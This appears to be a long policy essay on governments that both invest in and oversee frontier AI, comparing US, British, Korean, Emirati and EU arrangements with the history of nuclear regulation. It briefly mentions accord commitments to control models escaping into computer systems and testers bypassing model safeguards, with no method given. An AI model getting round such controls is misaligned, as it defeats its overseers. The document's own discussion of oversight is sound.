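- the government sets the company's broad objectives and leaves its management to the board
- politicians who can materially affect the company's business stay off that board
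- state-owned companies obey the same laws and regulations as their competitors
- competitors and others with a complaint can take it to an impartial court or tribunal.

The OECD also warns of the opposite fault, in which the state is such a passive or distant owner that nobody oversees the company properly. An owner can therefore press for safety as well as profit, but under the guidelines it should do so through published objectives rather than a private call to the regulator.

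France's arrangements fit this advice fairly well, because a dedicated agency in the finance ministry holds the state's shares in EDF and has no authority over the nuclear regulator. Lower Saxony's arrangements do not fit it, because its premier sits on Volkswagen's board. The guidelines apply to companies that the state controls, though, and Volkswagen is a borderline case because Lower Saxony has a fifth of the votes and a right to block decisions.

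The OECD's guidelines are not legally binding, and it relies on reviews and comparisons between countries to encourage governments to follow them. They would not have applied to Wirecard or Fiat Chrysler, which were not state-owned. When a finance minister champions a technology company the state does not own, there are no shares to move to another office, so any protection has to come from the regulator's own independence and powers.

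## Which governments now both invest in frontier AI and oversee it?

The US government owns shares in companies that make chips and other supplies for AI, while its Commerce Department decides which chips and models American companies may sell abroad. The government does not appear to own part of any company that develops frontier models, though President Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have supported the idea. An investment firm backed by Abu Dhabi already holds shares in several American developers. Britain and South Korea test AI models under the same ministries that support their domestic AI companies, and one office of the European Commission both enforces the EU's AI law and encourages the industry.

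### American stakes in chips, minerals and quantum computing

The Cato Institute counted 41 companies in which the second Trump administration had acquired equity, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (1 December 2026). Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* includes a *Wall Street Journal* tally from late October of 43 deals worth about $30 billion. Some of the deals gave the government warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price.

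Earlier administrations also bought stakes in private companies, but usually during a war or crisis and with Congress's approval, as in the bank rescues of 2008. Congress has not voted on the current portfolio. The American Action Forum lists the legal routes officials have used instead, including the Defense Production Act, the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip factories, and the conversion of government loans into shares.

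Intel is by far the largest investment. In August 2025, days after Trump called for its chief executive to resign, the government turned $8.9 billion of unpaid federal funding into 433.3 million shares, at about $20.50 each. The holding's value peaked at $61 billion and was about $41 billion in late October 2026. The terms limit the government's influence. *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the government has no seat on Intel's board and has agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The news site SAN reports that the government may buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories.

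| Company | Product | What the government received or agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Advanced chips | 9.9% of the shares for $8.9 billion |
| GlobalFoundries | Chips | About 2% of the shares |
| xLight | Lasers for chip-making | Equity for $150 million |
| IBM | Quantum computers | Equity for $1 billion |
| Eight other quantum companies | Quantum computing | Equity, mostly for at least $100 million each |
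| MP Materials | Rare-earth magnets | $400 million of preferred shares and a warrant, together worth about 15% of the company |

Most of the quantum deals had not closed by late October, and developers train today's frontier models on ordinary chips, not quantum computers. The Intel stake matters more for AI, because Intel is the only American-owned company that can make advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of the world's supply. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations told the *Journal* that the portfolio had "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer". Several departments negotiate the deals, so nobody is clearly responsible for deciding how the government should act as a shareholder in an industry it also regulates.

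### Proposals for stakes in AI developers

Altman first suggested a public stake to Trump in early 2025, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026). In June 2026 senior officials discussed with AI executives whether the companies might hand over shares voluntarily, with the returns going to households. Trump told reporters on 5 June that the public could become "a partner with the companies", and that Americans would then "like it better". He was therefore offering public ownership partly to win support for the industry, which makes it a form of promotion as well as a way to share the profits.

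Sanders introduced a compulsory version on 18 June. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a one-time tax of half the stock of every AI company with more than $200 million in annual AI sales. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business, so that the public would own half of that business only. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, estimates that the shares are worth $7 trillion. The fund would pay out 5% of its market value each year, or $350 billion, enough to give every American a little over $1,000.

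Seven commissioners would run the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate them from a list Congress supplies, and no more than four could belong to one party. According to a summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, they would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. With half the votes, they could block a harmful decision faster than Congress could pass a law, and without proving in court that a model was dangerous.

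But the commissioners would face the multitask problem, because the fund's value and the annual payment would be the measurable part of their job. The payment would also depend on share prices instead of profits. Since some leading developers lose money, the fund would probably have to sell shares each year to make the payment, which would give the commissioners a reason to want a high share price.

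David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected for almost the opposite reason. He feared that a government with shares in AI companies would control them too closely, and warned of "corporate-government fusion", in which officials could use AI to watch citizens, rewrite history and enforce political conformity. He found the Sanders plan tempting only as a "stupidity tax" on executives who had frightened the public about job losses. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* reports that Sacks also worried about what Democrats might do with the shares.

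Non-voting shares would answer much of Sacks's objection, because officials could not use them to direct a company, but the conflict of interest would remain. Voting shares would give the public's representatives a way to stop a dangerous project, but also the control that Sacks feared. The American Action Forum also points out that US competition law bars one person from serving on the boards of two competing companies, while the Sanders plan could give the government representatives on boards across the whole industry.

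In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was discussing a 5% stake for the US government. Ziady's *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* puts its value at $42.6 billion. Altman wanted other leading American developers to contribute 5% as well, to a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays for an annual dividend to residents. Unlike Alaska's fund, which holds shares in many industries, the new one would start with only AI companies.

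The plan would probably need a law. According to the American Action Forum, Congress would have to create the fund, choose an agency to hold the shares, and set rules for buying, selling and spending. Vice President JD Vance said Trump supported giving the public a stake, but Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reports that he preferred "pre-distribution" to handing out cash.

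There was no public sign by early December that any of these proposals had given the government shares in a developer. The *Journal*'s October breakdown listed no developers, and CBS News described the chipmaker Nvidia as the possible next investment. The Sanders bill had not received a committee hearing by July. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* reports that on 2 December he was still asking the Senate for immediate action on AI. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so he would have to reintroduce his in January 2027. Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump could veto the bill.

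In October Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, subject to its shareholders' approval. Boston 25 News' *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* describes the fund as an entity within the company, so the government would have no financial interest in it.

### What the same government does as overseer

In June 2026, while officials were talking to AI executives about shares, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a few government-approved partners. A source told CNN the reason was the model's advanced capabilities. Anthropic said around the start of July that the government had lifted export controls on its most advanced models after negotiations. Ziady reports that government scrutiny had held up releases by both companies.

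Export controls are regulation, because a company breaks the law if it supplies controlled technology abroad without permission. As far as the public record shows, the request to OpenAI was not regulation. OpenAI could perhaps have refused, but the government buys its products, can restrict its exports and might soon own some of its shares.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, is the US government's main tester of AI models. It checks them for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Companies take part voluntarily, and the centre cannot block a release. The Biden administration set up the centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. When the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, Commerce also gave it the promotional job of guarding against unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology. In December 2025 Trump ordered the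 department to identify state AI laws that it considered too burdensome.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer protection law. In September 2026 one of its officials confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC holds no shares in these companies and can take them to court, although Trump claims the power to dismiss its commissioners.

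On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The force is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead of the world, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026).

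On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force, apparently the same body, met the companies to discuss how they would carry out the accord. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates they agreed:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team, hires an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announces how it will set up controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
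- By 31 January 2027, each company has minimum standards for those controls, and aims to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

The dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promises. But each company hires its own auditor and appoints its own board committee, and the White House announced no penalty for missing a date. The officials and the companies also repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries about encryption "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". They may be right, but they gave this reassurance together, so the public got no separate opinion from the overseer.

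| Office | Role as investor or promoter | Role as overseer |
|---|---|---|
| President and White House staff | Negotiate stakes and discuss equity with AI companies | Asked OpenAI to limit a release; negotiated the accord |
| Commerce Department | Negotiated the Intel stake and other chip deals | Controls exports of chips and models; tests models |
| Defense Department | Invested in MP Materials; buys AI systems | Sets conditions for the systems it buys |
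| Treasury Department | Collects company taxes; would hold the Sanders fund | Its secretary sits on the Super Intelligence Force |
| Super Intelligence Force | Works to keep the United States in the lead | Appears to follow up the accord |
| Federal Trade Commission | None | Investigates developers and can sue them |

The Commerce Department's position is closest to the AEC's, because one secretary is responsible for investing in the industry, restricting its exports and testing its products. Unlike the AEC, which could refuse to license a reactor, Commerce's testers can only report what they find.

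### How much would a 5% stake matter?

If OpenAI had given the government 5% of its shares at its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the stake would have been worth $42.6 billion. If a safety decision, such as an order to delay a new model, then cut the company's value by a tenth, the public fund would lose $4.26 billion. The federal government spends about that much every five hours, so the loss alone would hardly affect its budget.

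The stake has since risen in value. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* reports that investors bought shares in November at about 47% above the March price. At that price the same 5% would be worth $62.5 billion, and a 10% fall would cost the fund $6.25 billion.

One objection is that the government already gains from OpenAI's success through tax. At the federal rate of 21%, a company that earns $100 of profit pays $21 in tax and its shareholders keep $79. If the whole $852 billion represents future profits after tax, the tax on those profits would be worth 21/79 of that amount, or about $226 billion. That is more than five times the proposed stake, yet few people see corporation tax as a reason why a government can't regulate companies.

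| If OpenAI is worth | $852 billion (March 2026) | $1,250 billion (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a 5% stake | $42.6 billion | $62.5 billion |
| Fund's loss if the company's value falls by a tenth | $4.26 billion | $6.25 billion |
| Value of future tax at 21% | $226 billion | $332 billion |
| Tax lost if the company's value falls by a tenth | $22.6 billion | $33.2 billion |

The tax figure is an upper estimate, because US companies can use past losses to reduce later tax bills and some of the profit may arise abroad. OpenAI made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Even so, the tax claim would be worth more than the stake as long as at least a fifth of the expected profit was taxed at the full rate. The stake would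 therefore add to a financial interest in OpenAI that the government already has.

Equity mainly adds an interest in one company. Suppose a regulator holds back an OpenAI model, and customers switch to a competitor whose value rises by as much as OpenAI's falls. The government's future tax revenue would stay about the same, but a fund that holds only OpenAI shares would lose $4.26 billion, so the government has a reason to favour OpenAI over its competitor. If the fund owned 5% of every developer, as Altman proposed, its gain on the competitor would cancel that loss, but it would still lose from a rule that slowed the whole industry. Altman's version protects competition better than a stake in a single company, but it gives the government a direct reason to oppose limits on frontier AI as a whole.

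Equity also makes the loss visible. Officials don't see a fall in the tax that OpenAI might pay in the 2030s, but a fund has a published value and a manager who must explain why it fell. Once a company is listed on a stock exchange, everyone can see any price drop on the day of a regulator's decision. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares in November, and investors expect OpenAI to follow in 2027.

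An owner, like any promoter, also loses from a disaster, but the fund's accounts would not include harm to everyone else. Suppose a delay would cost OpenAI's shareholders a tenth of the company's value, or $85.2 billion, and remove a 5% chance of an accident that destroyed the company and did $1 trillion of damage to other people. The delay would save shareholders an expected $42.6 billion and other people an expected $50 billion, so it would be worth its cost. But the fund's share would be $4.26 billion of the cost and only $2.13 billion of the expected savings, so a manager who looked only at the fund's returns would oppose the delay.

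A public dividend could also create a large group of voters who lose money when a regulator acts. Under the Sanders plan, a 10% fall in AI share prices would cut each person's annual payment by about $100. Sanders told the Senate that 81% of Americans think Congress is doing too little to regulate AI, so voters might accept smaller payments in exchange for safety, but they gave that answer before they were receiving a dividend.

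Tens of millions of American families may soon own AI shares without the federal government holding a stake. The government has opened investment accounts, called Trump Accounts, for more than 70 million children. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, plans to give each active account one share, and Elon Musk has promised another. BOL News' *Musk pledges SpaceX shares as Trump accounts top 70 million* values the two shares at about $255, or nearly $18 billion for all the children. Business Today's *Trump Accounts hit $1 billion in family and friend contributions* quotes Brad Gerstner, an investor who backs the accounts, as wanting "everybody to own shares of Nvidia, in Anthropic, in OpenAI". Because the children would own the shares, no regulator would sell or manage them, but parents would still complain to politicians if the price fell.

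### Where the roles have collided

The clearest American conflict of interest concerns export controls on the chips used to train AI models. The controls are meant to stop China's armed forces and AI companies from getting the most powerful chips, yet the government has let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) says a January 2026 rule applied this arrangement to licences for AI chips, and puts the government's share at an estimated 15 to 20%. Trump had announced 25% for one Nvidia chip the month before. Even at 15 to 20%, $10 billion of sales would bring the government $1.5 billion to $2 billion, and it would get nothing if the licensing office refused. Congress banned fees for licence applications when it rewrote the export control law in 2018, so critics doubt that the arrangement is legal.

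The government now decides whether a sale is safe and earns income only if it approves the sale. The payments do not prove that money drove the approvals. Officials also argued that selling weaker chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

Trump has also promoted Nvidia more directly. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, left on 12 November 2026 over a relationship that raised national security questions. Trump pressed for his return and called him vital to America's lead over China. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November after senior officials gave assurances that his return posed no risk, according to UA.News' *Trump considers US government stake in Nvidia*. Congress was about to question him about export controls. The next day Trump said it was "probably not too late" for the government to take a stake in Nvidia.

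CBS News reports that Trump personally holds tens of millions of dollars in Nvidia shares. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments and denies any conflict of interest. Selling the shares would end that private interest, but his administration would still judge the security risks of a company it considers essential to the country.

Officials made a similar bargain over electricity for AI. In October 2025 the government agreed an $80 billion deal to have Westinghouse reactors under construction by 2030, partly to meet demand from data centres. CSIS reports that the administration promised to help with permits and reduce regulatory difficulties. The reactors will also need licences from the NRC, so the government has promised to help a company with decisions that a federal regulator is supposed to make independently.

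The conflict can also come from the government's role as a customer. In early 2026 the Defense Department used a security power to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. The dispute was over the company's own safety limits and did not involve a government shareholding.

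There is no documented case of a financial stake changing an American safety decision about a frontier model. This is weak evidence that stakes are harmless, because the government seems not to have owned any developer and rarely publishes its requests to them. The GPT-5.6 episode shows that officials could restrict a company while discussing shares in it. Nobody outside the government knows whether they would have asked for more without those talks.

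CBS News reports that Democrats in Congress have asked for documents on several mining deals in which the government took stakes, and worry that nothing prevents its shareholdings from influencing permits and other regulatory decisions. They will have more power to investigate when they take control of Congress in January 2027.

### One ministry in Britain and another in South Korea

In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology runs both the AI Security Institute and the government's programme of investment in domestic AI. The institute, which opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models, usually with the developers' cooperation, but cannot stop a release. It has published findings unfavourable to the industry, including in 2025 that its testers could get around the safeguards of every system they examined.

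In June 2025 the British government set aside up to £500 million for its Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British AI companies with money and computing power and can take shares in them. In April 2026 the unit joined private investors in financing Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that David Silver, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded to build more capable learning systems. If the company succeeds, the AI Security Institute could one day test models from a company that its own department partly owns.

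The sums are small. If the unit invested all £500 million and the shares it bought fell by a tenth, it would lose £50 million. The department's ambition to build a leading British company may matter more than the money, as a similar ambition did in Germany with Wirecard. The institute also has little protection from a change of policy, because Parliament has given it no separate legal status. Ministers changed its name and narrowed its focus in February 2025 without a new law.

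The department also combines both roles in its agreements with foreign developers. Its July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI, which is not legally binding, covered investment in British data centres, the use of OpenAI's products in public services, and cooperation with the institute on safety research. The memorandum gives the testers useful access, but the department also looks to OpenAI for investment, so a public dispute over a test result could put both at risk.

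The Labour Party promised in 2024 to bring in binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but by September 2026 the government had not introduced a bill to do so. Britain therefore has no regulator of frontier models, although one government department both invests in frontier AI and tests it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires the Ministry of Science and ICT to support research, data centres and AI companies. It also sets safety duties for very large models and extra duties for AI in sensitive areas such as health care. The same ministry enforces these duties, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The country's AI Safety Institute is part of a research institute that the ministry funds.

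The ministry is also running a competition to create national champions. In August 2025 it chose five teams to build Korean foundation models, large models that others can adapt for many uses, and gave them access to scarce chips and data. The science minister at the time, Bae Kyung-hoon, had previously led LG AI Research, one of the five. In January 2026 the ministry eliminated two teams, including one from Naver, whose former AI chief was then the president's senior adviser on AI. The ministry was therefore not simply protecting its favourites. But it was judging which models performed best, which does not show whether it would order the eventual winner to withdraw a model that the state had paid to develop.

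Korea has partly separated investment in AI from oversight of it. Its 150 trillion won fund for strategic industries can buy shares in companies, and the government intends about 30 trillion won of it for AI. The country's financial authorities and state development bank run the fund, so the science ministry does not manage its portfolio. The ministry and the fund's managers still answer to the same president, who wants Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers.

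### The Emirati shareholder and the European Commission

The government of Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), both invests in frontier AI companies and sets policy on AI. In 2024 Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, and G42, an Emirati AI company, set up an investment firm called MGX, which has bought shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs MGX, G42 and the Abu Dhabi council that sets the emirate's policy on AI and advanced technology.

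This arrangement puts ownership, industrial strategy and national security under one person. The main national safety guidance, a charter published in 2024, is not legally binding. MGX's small shareholdings probably give it little control over American companies, and the UAE could hardly regulate their training in the United States anyway. The UAE's interests are more directly at stake in the large data centre campus that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI plans to be a major user. An Emirati official who tried to restrict what ran there would be acting against a project led by one of the country's most powerful men.

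The US Commerce Department is the strongest outside check on the campus, because the advanced chips need American export licences. The US government has mixed motives too, because under the 2025 agreement that opened the way for the chips, the UAE promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as those it was building at home.

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers of the governments compared here. Its AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models, order their withdrawal and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office must also encourage European AI, and its parent department promotes plans for large public-private computing centres, to which the Commission has committed €20 billion. But most of the companies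 the office regulates are American, and the EU owns no part of them, so a fine would cost Europe little directly. The conflict of interest would be greater with Mistral, a French developer partly owned by France's public investment bank.

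## What does a stake in a technology do to a state's willingness to accept international limits?

A government that has invested money or prestige in an industry may also have to negotiate limits on it with other states. The best-documented case is nuclear testing in the 1950s. The AEC designed, made and tested American warheads, and for several years its chairman was also President Eisenhower's main source of scientific advice on whether the tests were dangerous and whether the country could safely stop them. Although the AEC made weapons for the state rather than promoting a weapons industry, it stood to lose from a test ban much as a promoter would from limits on its industry.

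### The fallout debate

On 1 March 1954 the AEC tested a hydrogen bomb called Bravo at Bikini in the Pacific. It exploded with about two and a half times the force its designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the crew died that September. Strauss wrongly told reporters that the boat must have been well inside the danger zone. The AEC took almost a year to publish its main report on fallout from large bombs.

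The tests in Nevada were smaller but closer to American homes. Papers Past's *Dangers from Tests* reports that in April 1955 Strauss said their fallout had "barely added" to natural radiation and attacked "reckless and alarming" predictions. He was roughly right about the average dose to the whole body, but children drank milk from cows that had eaten grass contaminated with radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland. In the early 1960s an AEC scientist, Harold Knapp, calculated high doses to children near the test site, and some of his colleagues resisted publishing his report. In the 1990s government scientists estimated, with a wide margin of error, that the Nevada tests would cause tens of thousands of thyroid cancers.

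No outside regulator licensed the tests, so the AEC was judging the safety of its own work. It also paid for much of the research on fallout. Strauss later pointed out that he had asked the National Academy of Sciences for a separate study, funded by the Rockefeller Foundation. Public alarm eventually changed the rules for civilian radiation too. Walker and Wellock report that expert committees cut their recommended limit for workers to an average of 5 rem a year (a rem measures radiation's biological effect), and that the AEC adopted the new limits from January 1961. The committees said they had no evidence that the old limits were dangerous. In 1959 Eisenhower created a Federal Radiation Council to advise him on standards, with the AEC's chairman as only one of its members.

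### The weapons laboratories and the test ban

In the 1956 election campaign, the Democratic candidate, Adlai Stevenson, proposed ending hydrogen bomb tests. Sixteen days before the vote, the White House released Strauss's *Memorandum for the President* (1956), which defended the administration's position and named scientists who endorsed it. Strauss was publicly siding with the president on an election issue that affected the programme of the technical agency he headed.

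The following spring Harold Stassen, who led the American side at disarmament talks in London, suggested that all the nuclear powers stop testing for twelve months. *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, April 20, 1957* records Strauss's objections. He would accept a limit on the size or number of tests, or on their fallout, but he thought a halt would end weapons development because scientists would drift away from the laboratories. He argued that the Soviet Union could keep its scientists at work, break the agreement and end up far ahead. Stassen thought the laboratories could survive a year's pause if limited testing followed. Strauss also played down the danger from fallout, and Stassen replied that scientists did not know how great it was. Strauss may have been sincere on every point, but Stassen had no laboratory to check Strauss's technical claims.

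In June 1957 Strauss took Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, and two other physicists from the AEC's Livermore laboratory in California to see Eisenhower. According to the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter *Test Ban* (1957), the physicists said they could already cut a bomb's fallout by 95% and could make it "essentially negligible" with further work, which implied four or five more years of tests. That week Eisenhower predicted an "absolutely clean bomb", although he still meant to negotiate. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, wrote to urge him not to reverse his position on a test ban, according to *Notes for Chapter Nineteen* of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*.

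The AEC's scientists disagreed among themselves. The federation's chapter of more than 50 members at Los Alamos, the older weapons laboratory, answered that a cleaner bomb mattered much less than reducing the risk of war. But Strauss had influence with Eisenhower. In August, *Memorandum for Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (1957) noted that Eisenhower did not want to decide on the next test series or the disarmament talks without hearing Strauss's view.

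The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President, White House, Washington* (1957) describes an October meeting at which the physicist Isidor Rabi told Eisenhower that he had made a great mistake in accepting the views of Teller and Ernest Lawrence, Livermore's founder. Rabi argued that more nuclear tests would improve American weapons but let the Soviet Union catch up. Eisenhower recalled having often said that a country in the lead should agree to stop and "freeze our advantage". On that reasoning, a stake in a technology can make a state more willing to accept limits, as long as it is ahead.

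After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, Eisenhower appointed James Killian of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as his science adviser and set up a committee of scientists that reported directly to him. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with James Killian, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), Killian said that Strauss had kept scientists with doubts about the atomic programme away from the president. He was recalling opponents nearly thirty years later, but the records from 1957 broadly support him. Killian's committee voted to back test-ban talks. Only Herbert York voted against, and he later became a strong advocate of a ban.

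A group under the physicist Hans Bethe then studied whether a halt was technically feasible. It included people from the AEC, the Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency, and all of them agreed to its report in March 1958, according to Bethe's covering letter (1958). They had to agree only on the technical findings, not on whether a ban was a good idea. When Strauss brought Dulles plans for more tests that June, Dulles approved them but insisted on keeping the freedom to agree to a suspension afterwards (U.S. Department of State, *Memorandum of Conversation with Admiral Strauss*, 1958). Strauss left the AEC at the end of the month. Eastern and Western experts met in Geneva that summer and designed a network of stations to detect tests, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the autumn.

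Teller and his allies then attacked the Geneva design. Underground tests in Nevada in October 1958 had produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed, and a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that a bomb exploded in a large cavity would be much harder to detect. Killian blamed these attacks for souring the talks. But later experiments confirmed that a cavity muffles an explosion, so the people with the most to lose from a ban had found a real weakness in the design. The theory of advocates would predict this. The problem before 1957 was that the president heard mainly one advocate.

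The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, as Strauss had feared it might, but the American laboratories had kept enough staff to begin testing underground within two weeks. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other states could detect them from a distance. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman by then, supported the treaty, as did the director of Los Alamos. Teller and the director of Livermore opposed it. The military chiefs supported it on condition that underground testing continued and the laboratories stayed strong. About two-thirds of all American nuclear tests took place after the treaty. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons.

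### An agency to argue for limits

In September 1961 Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) to give limits on weapons their own advocate in the government. Its director advised the president and the secretary of state on arms control, and ran negotiations under the secretary's direction. The agency could commission its own research, so it did not have to rely on the weapons laboratories for every technical answer. Congress added to its powers in the 1970s by requiring departments that proposed major weapons to report to Congress on the weapons' effect on arms control, and by requiring ACDA to assess whether agreements to export nuclear technology would help nuclear weapons spread.

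The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) was much smaller than the bodies it argued with, with a few hundred staff and a budget of roughly $10 million a year in the 1960s, when the AEC spent more than $2 billion. Its best result was probably the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. Some State Department officials preferred a nuclear fleet shared among the NATO allies, which the Soviet Union saw as a way for West Germany to get the bomb. William Foster, ACDA's first director, pressed for the treaty instead, and President Johnson eventually gave up the plan for the fleet. The treaty might still have come about without ACDA, because the Soviet Union wanted it too.

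Although the law guaranteed ACDA's existence, each president decided how far it would argue for limits and could ignore its director's advice. Gerard Smith, the director under Nixon, had attended the 1957 meeting with Strauss as a State Department official. He led the talks that produced the first limits on Soviet and American missiles in 1972, while Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, held separate negotiations with Moscow without telling him. After senators complained that the deal favoured the Soviet Union, the Nixon administration cut ACDA's budget by about a third and replaced most of its senior officials. President Reagan later appointed directors who doubted the value of arms control.

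After the Cold War, supporters of merging ACDA into the State Department said that it duplicated the department's work. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, wanted to abolish several foreign affairs agencies. In April 1997 the Clinton administration agreed to the merger, days before the Senate approved a chemical weapons treaty that Helms had held up. ACDA closed on 1 April 1999, and its work passed to an under secretary of state. Critics feared that the case for limits would reach the president only after the department had weighed it against its other interests. In 2001 President Bush gave the post to John Bolton, a critic of arms control treaties, but the Reagan years suggest that a separate ACDA would not have resisted for long.

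### The International Atomic Energy Agency's two jobs

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in Vienna in 1957, also has a dual mandate. Under its statute, it must seek to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and ensure, as far as it can, that its help is not used for any military purpose. Promoters of atomic energy played a large part in setting it up. Strauss led the American delegation, which offered 5,000 kilograms of enriched uranium, and the agency's first head was Sterling Cole, a former chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

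The agency now divides the work between departments. The Department of Safeguards sends inspectors to count nuclear material and check that nobody has diverted it. Other departments help members with power reactors, cancer treatment, crops and water. This is functional separation within one agency, since all the departments answer to the same director general and a board of 35 governments. Safeguards take a little over a third of the regular budget, and voluntary contributions pay for most of the technical help.

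Critics say that when the International Atomic Energy Agency promotes nuclear technology, it spreads knowledge that its inspectors then have to monitor. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency had given about $55 million of technical help over a decade to Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, which the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. Much of this help had nothing to do with reactors. Promotion and inspection also compete for money. Developing countries expect spending on technical help to keep pace with spending on inspection, which makes it harder to agree on a larger inspectorate.

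The worst known failure of the International Atomic Energy Agency came from its inspectors' limited powers rather than its promotional role. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors reported that its declared material was in order. Under the rules of the time, they checked the sites a state declared and had little power to look elsewhere. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access, though each state decides whether to accept it. The promotional role has also not always stopped the agency from acting against a state. Its board found Iran in breach of its obligations in 2005 and again in 2025, and in 2007 it suspended 22 technical projects there. The board could impose this mild penalty only because the agency provided technical help as well as inspections.

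Defenders of the dual mandate say that states would not have let inspectors in without something in return. This was largely true in the early years, when states mostly accepted inspection as a condition of receiving fuel and equipment. The Non-Proliferation Treaty formalized the bargain by guaranteeing the right to peaceful nuclear energy to states that gave up the bomb. But the chemical weapons treaty has 193 members, more than the IAEA, and its inspectorate does little to promote the chemical industry. States join partly because members may not sell certain chemicals to non-members. States can therefore have a material reason to join even if the inspectorate itself doesn't provide the benefits. The comparison slightly favors the chemical treaty, because it bans the weapons for everyone, while the nuclear treaty lets five countries keep theirs.

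### A duty to separate, with little enforcement

The Convention on Nuclear Safety has required its members to separate regulators from promoters since 1996, but it has no inspectors or penalties. Every three years each member reports on its own performance, and the others read the report and ask questions at a meeting whose debates are confidential. The hope is that governments will improve to avoid embarrassment in front of their peers.

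Japan belonged to the convention the whole time its regulator was part of the industry ministry. In 2007 Japan invited a team of foreign experts to review the regulator under an IAEA programme. They judged it effectively independent of the ministry's energy promoters and suggested only that the law could make this clearer. India joined in 2005 with a regulator that answered to its Atomic Energy Commission, whose chairman also ran the department that builds reactors. India's national auditor criticised the arrangement in 2012, and a decade later the regulator still had no founding law of its own.

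After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to set firmer safety goals, including for existing plants. The United States and Russia, both with large reactor fleets, opposed the amendment, and in 2015 members settled for a non-binding declaration. American officials argued, fairly, that ratifying an amendment would take years and leave members under different rules, but owners of old plants also had the most to pay. The European Union has gone further. Its nuclear safety directive requires a separate regulator, and the European Commission can take a government to court for failing to provide one.

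### Proposals for an international AI agency

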